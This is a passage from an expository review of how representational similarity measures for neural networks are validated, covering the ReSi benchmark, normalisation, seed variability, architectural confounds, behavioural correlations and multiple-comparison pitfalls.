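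Ordinal measures use only which of two inputs is closer to a third, not how much closer, so they can miss a real difference in scale between parts of a representation. They can also be slow, because 1,000 inputs give almost 500 million such comparisons. A faster check is to remove the most extreme inputs and recalculate CKA. If the result changes a lot, researchers still have to decide whether those inputs are errors or part of the difference between the networks.

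### Normalising before comparing

The ReSi benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance. Orthogonal Procrustes scales each matrix to norm 1, while the size-and-shape distance keeps the original size. On the random-label test with BERT and SST2, orthogonal Procrustes has an AUPRC of 0.49 and the size-and-shape distance has 0.86. A random ranking would get about 0.31.

If $a$ and $b$ are the norms of the two centred matrices and $c$ is their Procrustes similarity, the squared size-and-shape distance is

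$$d^2=(a-b)^2+2ab(1-c)$$

Scaling both norms to 1 removes the first term and leaves $2(1-c)$. For example, suppose networks in group F have norm 10 and those in group G have norm 20.

| Pair | $c$ | Squared distance, norm 1 | Squared distance, original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| F with F | 0.80 | 0.40 | 40 |
| F with G | 0.85 | 0.30 | 160 |
| G with G | 0.80 | 0.40 | 160 |

After normalisation, the between-group pairs are the closest, so the measure gets the order wrong. Without normalisation, it separates F from G, but pairs within G are as far apart as pairs from different groups. Larger activations increase the measured distance for the same difference in shape.

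Klabunde and colleagues suggest that worse results after normalisation could mean that the size of the activations carries information, but they did not test this separately. On the test with altered training sentences, orthogonal Procrustes scores higher, 0.52 to 0.43. Chance is about 0.49, so neither score is convincing evidence of separation.

Running a measure with and without normalisation shows how much its score depends on size. But each extra setting tried makes it more likely that the measure passes by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the preprocessing on one set of networks and reporting the score on another, which requires training more networks.

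## What a passed test does and does not show

When a similarity measure separates groups of networks, researchers usually take this as a sign that the measure is good. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Networks within a group share a recipe, and networks from different groups do not.
2. Their representations therefore differ more between groups than within them.
3. A good measure must therefore give within-group pairs higher scores.

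Researchers know which networks differ in architecture, training data or random seed. Whether the networks' representations differ accordingly is harder to check, because comparing representations requires a similarity measure, and the test is meant to find out whether such a measure works.

Even if all three premises hold, they imply only that good measures pass, and poor ones may pass too. Suppose nine in ten good measures and six in ten poor ones would pass a certain test. If a measure is initially as likely to be good as poor, passing raises the odds that it is good to only 3:2, while failing lowers them to 1:4.

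### Repeated runs of one recipe can differ

*Convergent Learning* (2015) tested whether networks with different random starting weights learn the same features, and found that some clusters of units in one network were quite similar to clusters in another. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) varied only the starting weights and found substantial differences in the intermediate and higher layers of networks that classified images about equally well. They attribute these differences to how the examples of each category align, which training does not fully determine.

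Early layers vary less between runs than later ones. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, a study of the monkey visual cortex, cites a consistency above 0.95 between runs for AlexNet's third layer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes that consistency falls with depth. This is a problem for tests that group networks by design, because most of them compare the last hidden layer.

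Language networks also vary with the random seed. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2023) cites evidence that changing only the fine-tuning seed changes about 8 per cent of predictions on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that, on average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important "interpretable units" in explanations of a network's decisions differ between seeds.

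Variation between seeds undermines a test only if it is as large as the difference between groups. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) checked this for trained and untrained networks as models of brain responses, using four seeds for the untrained version of each of four architectures. Overall, the variation between seeds was smaller than the gap between trained and untrained networks, though seeds varied more for ResNet and VGG than for the vision transformer. But training makes a very large difference, so variation between seeds might still be as large as the difference between networks trained on two similar datasets.

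In one ReSi test, networks in the same group may well vary too much. The test groups GraphSAGE networks by whether they were trained on the Flickr image graph with correct, 25 per cent random or fully random labels. Klabunde and colleagues draw new random labels for each seed, so the five networks in the fully random group were each trained on a different set of labels. It is unclear why these five should resemble each other more than they resemble other networks.

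Fourteen of the 24 measures, including Procrustes, RSA and nearest-neighbour Jaccard, have an AUPRC between 0.42 and 0.46 on this test, where chance is about 0.31. A measure would get about 0.41 if it rated the fully random networks as the least similar to each other and could not tell the other two groups apart. Other rankings could give the same score, but if these measures rank the groups this way, part of their apparent failure comes from the test's design.

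Researchers also decide how much networks in the same group can vary. Fine-tuning with different seeds changes BERT relatively little, so members of a group would be trivially easy to recognise if they all started from the same pretrained network. Klabunde and colleagues therefore start from BERT networks that others had pretrained with different seeds.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes a tension between wanting networks to share a universal structure and wanting to detect meaningful differences between seeds. It compares four language models that differ in seed and finds very similar large-scale structure. However, one part develops differently, with tokens breaking away from the main body in two runs but not the other two. A test that treats all variation between seeds as noise penalises a measure for detecting such a difference.

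### Different recipes can lead to similar networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* that convolutional networks and transformers can make similar patterns of errors after training on the same task. Similar errors do not prove that the networks' representations are similar. But if the representations are similar, a test based on family labels penalises a measure for correctly scoring them that way, as may have happened with the self-supervised networks.

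Tests that compare layers of one network have a related problem, because layers that are further apart are not always less similar. If one block with a skip connection adds $u$ to the representation $h$ and the next block subtracts it again, the three successive representations are $h$, $h+u$ and $h$. The first and last are identical, so an accurate measure would rate them as more similar than adjacent representations, which violates the expected order. Recording activations only after complete blocks, as in ReSi, does not prevent this. Such cancellation is probably rare in BERT, since most measures order its layers almost perfectly.

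Redundant layers can also disturb the order of similarity scores. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) found that BERT's layers form blocks with similar functions, and that these blocks stay fairly consistent across three seeds. Neighboring layers within a block differ little, so small fluctuations can decide which pair scores higher.

### Checking behaviour after training

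Klabunde and colleagues addressed these doubts by keeping only groups whose accuracies differed clearly after training. For ResNet18, they kept the groups with 0, 50 and 75 per cent random labels. They excluded both vision transformers from the test that adds noise to the training images because their groups did not meet this condition. Similarly, they used the last hidden layer because the predictions come directly from it, so they could use the predictions to check whether a network had learned to rely on a shortcut.

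This check removes groups whose different training had little effect. But Klabunde and colleagues concede that two networks with identical behaviour can still work differently internally, and that this could distort the scores. They add that the tests still show whether a designed property can be inferred from the representations alone.

Selecting groups by accuracy gives each group its own range of accuracies, so a measure that ignored the activations and compared only the accuracies of two networks would separate the groups almost perfectly. A measure can therefore pass the test by detecting little more than how well each network does its task.

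### Passing on a trivial cue

On the random-label test for ResNet18 and ImageNet100, ten of the 24 measures have a perfect AUPRC of 1.00. Linear CKA is one of them. Another is magnitude difference, which reduces each network to a single number:

$$d_{\mathrm{mag}}(X,Y)=\big|\,\|\bar x\|-\|\bar y\|\,\big|$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the mean activation vectors of the two networks, before centring. ResNet18's activations cannot be negative in this layer, so the length of the mean vector roughly reflects how strongly the units respond overall. If both networks' mean vectors have length 10, the distance between the networks is 0, even if they arrange the images in unrelated ways.

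CKA subtracts the mean vector before comparing the networks, so it cannot use this cue. Both measures pass, but they detect different consequences of training on random labels. Their scores differ clearly on the other ReSi tests on ResNet18. The first three columns of scores give AUPRC, where chance is about 0.31, and the last two give Spearman correlations with differences in behaviour.

| Measure | Random labels | Shortcuts | Added noise | Accuracy difference | Output difference |
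|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour Jaccard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| RSA | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (norm 1) | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| PWCCA | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Soft correlation match | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Magnitude difference | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.16 | −0.38 |

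Magnitude difference is barely better than chance at separating networks that rely on shortcuts to different degrees, or networks trained with different amounts of noise. Its correlation with output difference has the wrong sign. It beats Procrustes on the random-label test, but preferring it in general on that basis would be hard to defend.

The same happens with BERT on film reviews, where concentricity difference, which also compares one number per network, has an AUPRC of 0.96 on the random-label test and CKA has 0.59. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that concentricity may reveal how far BERT was trained to memorise its data. That would be useful to know about BERT, but it would not make concentricity difference a good general measure of similarity. Including such simple measures in every test would show how strong the evidence from a pass is.

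### Confounds in families of pretrained networks

Researchers who download pretrained networks instead of training their own have less control over other differences, such as layer width. In Bo and colleagues' collection, the last hidden layers of the seven convolutional networks have 2,048 or 4,096 units, while those of the three transformers (one a hybrid with a ResNet) have 768 or 1,024. If we score each pair by the ratio of its widths, counting equal widths as most similar, we can separate pairs of convolutional networks from mixed pairs with a ROC-AUC of 0.94 without using any activations.

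Bo and colleagues tested whether soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers because the networks differ in width, meaning the number of units. They randomly selected 768 units from each network, repeated this five times and averaged the similarities. Soft matching still separated the two groups, and the new similarities had a correlation of 0.997 with the originals, so differences in the number of units do not explain the result. The control covers only soft matching, and 768 units from a wide layer may still spread their variance differently from 768 units that make up a whole layer.

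Training recipes are harder to separate from architecture. In ReSi, the ResNets and VGGs are trained from scratch on ImageNet100 with stochastic gradient descent, for 200 epochs in batches of 128. The vision transformers start from weights pretrained on a larger dataset and use the AdamW optimiser for 300 epochs in batches of 512. This does not affect ReSi's results, because its tests never compare different architectures. But anyone who used these networks to test whether a measure tells architecture families apart would also be comparing training recipes.

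A measure may group different sizes of one design because they share a training recipe, even if the architecture itself matters little. These networks often come from the same team, which uses the same training script, data augmentation and preprocessing for all of them. The best way to separate the two effects is to train every architecture with every recipe. If networks with the same architecture and different recipes score as more similar than networks with different architectures and the same recipe, architecture has the larger effect on that measure. Training all these combinations takes a lot of compute for large networks, which is one reason researchers use pretrained families.

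### Do measures that separate designs also track behaviour?

Comparing measures with behaviour avoids the assumption that differently built networks have different representations. Ding and colleagues correlate distance from the most accurate network with difference in accuracy. As we have seen, all three of their measures tracked the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT networks on misleading sentence pairs. Four other tests gave mixed results:

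| Networks | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ten seeds, with principal components deleted | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Smaller BERT, 100 combinations of seeds | Accuracy on a test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Smaller BERT, 100 combinations of seeds | Accuracy on a numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-14, 100 seeds | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

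The values are Spearman correlations. The measures track the large changes caused by deleting components, but hardly track how ordinary training runs differ on unusual inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons: accuracy varied less between these runs than on the misleading sentence pairs, and varying the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together may be harder to account for. No measure is best on every test, and Procrustes is the most consistent.

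ReSi compares all pairs of ten networks instead of using one reference, which makes difference in accuracy a poorer standard for testing similarity measures. Suppose one network misclassifies the first 20 of 100 images and another misclassifies the last 20. Both have an accuracy of 80 per cent, but their predictions differ on 40 images. Two networks with equally low accuracy can also be very different from each other.

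Klabunde and colleagues therefore also compare the outputs on each input. They calculate the share of inputs on which the predicted classes differ, and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The output differences in the earlier table use this divergence.

Even for a single measure, the results vary greatly between architectures and datasets. On ImageNet100, CKA's correlation with accuracy difference is 0.36 for ResNet18, −0.07 for ResNet34 and −0.26 for ViT-B/32. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 0.90 for ViT-L/32, where most other measures also have high correlations. The ten ViT-L/32 networks probably differed much more in accuracy than the others, which would make the differences easier to detect.

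A measure that separates networks by design does not reliably track differences in their behaviour. In the ResNet18 table, soft correlation match has the highest correlation with output difference but is among the worst at separating noise levels, while RSA shows the opposite pattern. CKA does comparatively well on both tests. For GraphSAGE, RSA has a correlation of 0.63 with output difference but an AUPRC of only 0.42 on random labels. RSM norm difference, which compares two networks' tables of distances between inputs by size as well as pattern, has a correlation of −0.04 and an AUPRC of 0.92.

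This disagreement arises partly because the design tests compare groups with large differences in training, while the behavioural tests compare repeated runs of one recipe. A measure may detect large differences but miss small ones. The behavioural correlations also come from only ten networks each, so many of the differences between measures could be due to chance.

Bo and colleagues use a broader mix of 19 trained and untrained vision networks. They train a linear classifier on each network's activations for each of 20 image datasets, then compare the classifiers' predictions on held-out images using nine behavioural measures, such as which classes they confuse and which images they get right. The average correlation between representational and behavioural similarity is 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA.

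In this study, measures that separate trained from untrained networks well also track behaviour well. Procrustes has a d-prime of 3.73 for that separation, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Soft matching, however, is best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with a d-prime of 1.61, while no behavioural measure exceeds 0.61 for the same separation. Soft matching therefore detects an architectural difference that has little effect on these behavioural tests.

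The high correlations for Procrustes, CKA and RSA may come largely from including untrained networks. Training changes both representations and behaviour so much that a measure could get a high correlation just by separating trained from untrained networks, even if it missed differences among the trained ones. Calculating the correlation for trained networks alone would show how much of it remains.

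### Behaviour or construction as the standard

Bo and colleagues argue that behaviour is the more informative standard. Neuroscientists often take high similarity between a network and the brain as evidence that the two serve the same function, so a measure that ignores behavioural differences can mislead them. Behavioural measures also agree with each other more than representational measures do, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.58 respectively. This makes behaviour a more stable standard, although the behavioural measures agree partly because they all use the same predictions.

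However, a chosen set of tasks tests only part of what a network can do. Ding and colleagues object to defining similarity by accuracy on a handful of probes, because these may miss other differences between representations. Comparing representations directly can reveal differences like those between the fine-tuned BERT networks before anyone has thought of a behavioural test that would show them.

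People may also want to know how a system is built. The owner of a language model might suspect that another model is a copy of it, or a neuroscientist might ask whether the brain uses something like convolution. Bo and colleagues accept that networks can produce similar outputs through different internal processes, and that a measure can be valid without matching behaviour exactly.

The standard should therefore depend on the claim. If the claim is that two networks do the same thing, behavioural evidence matters more, and a measure's success at separating architecture families is weak support. A test on networks whose construction is known is more relevant to claims about origin or internal design, provided it controls for width, training recipe and other differences.

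### Choosing a measure by the result it gives

If researchers choose a measure because it separates architecture families well, citing that separation as evidence that the families differ is circular, because they assumed the difference when they chose the measure. The choice of measure also affects how large the difference appears. In the 35-network study, RSA's d-prime is almost four times SVCCA's on the same networks.

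The separation can still be evidence if the researchers chose the measure in advance, because the measure could have failed to separate the families. A permutation test shows how often it would do as well by chance. Trying many measures and reporting the best one weakens this evidence. If there is no real difference between families, the chance that at least one of 24 independent measures passes a 5 per cent threshold is 71 per cent. Real measures are correlated, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5 per cent.

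Researchers can correct for trying many measures, much as they can for choosing the best layer, by recording the highest score among all the measures after each shuffle of the family labels. This correction does not show whether architecture, width or the training recipe caused the separation, and it does not justify reporting the highest d-prime as the size of the difference between families.

This objection applies less to a result that contradicts the family labels. For example, Wu and colleagues found that self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. Their fusion method may have contributed to this result, but preferring measures with a high d-prime would have made it less likely.
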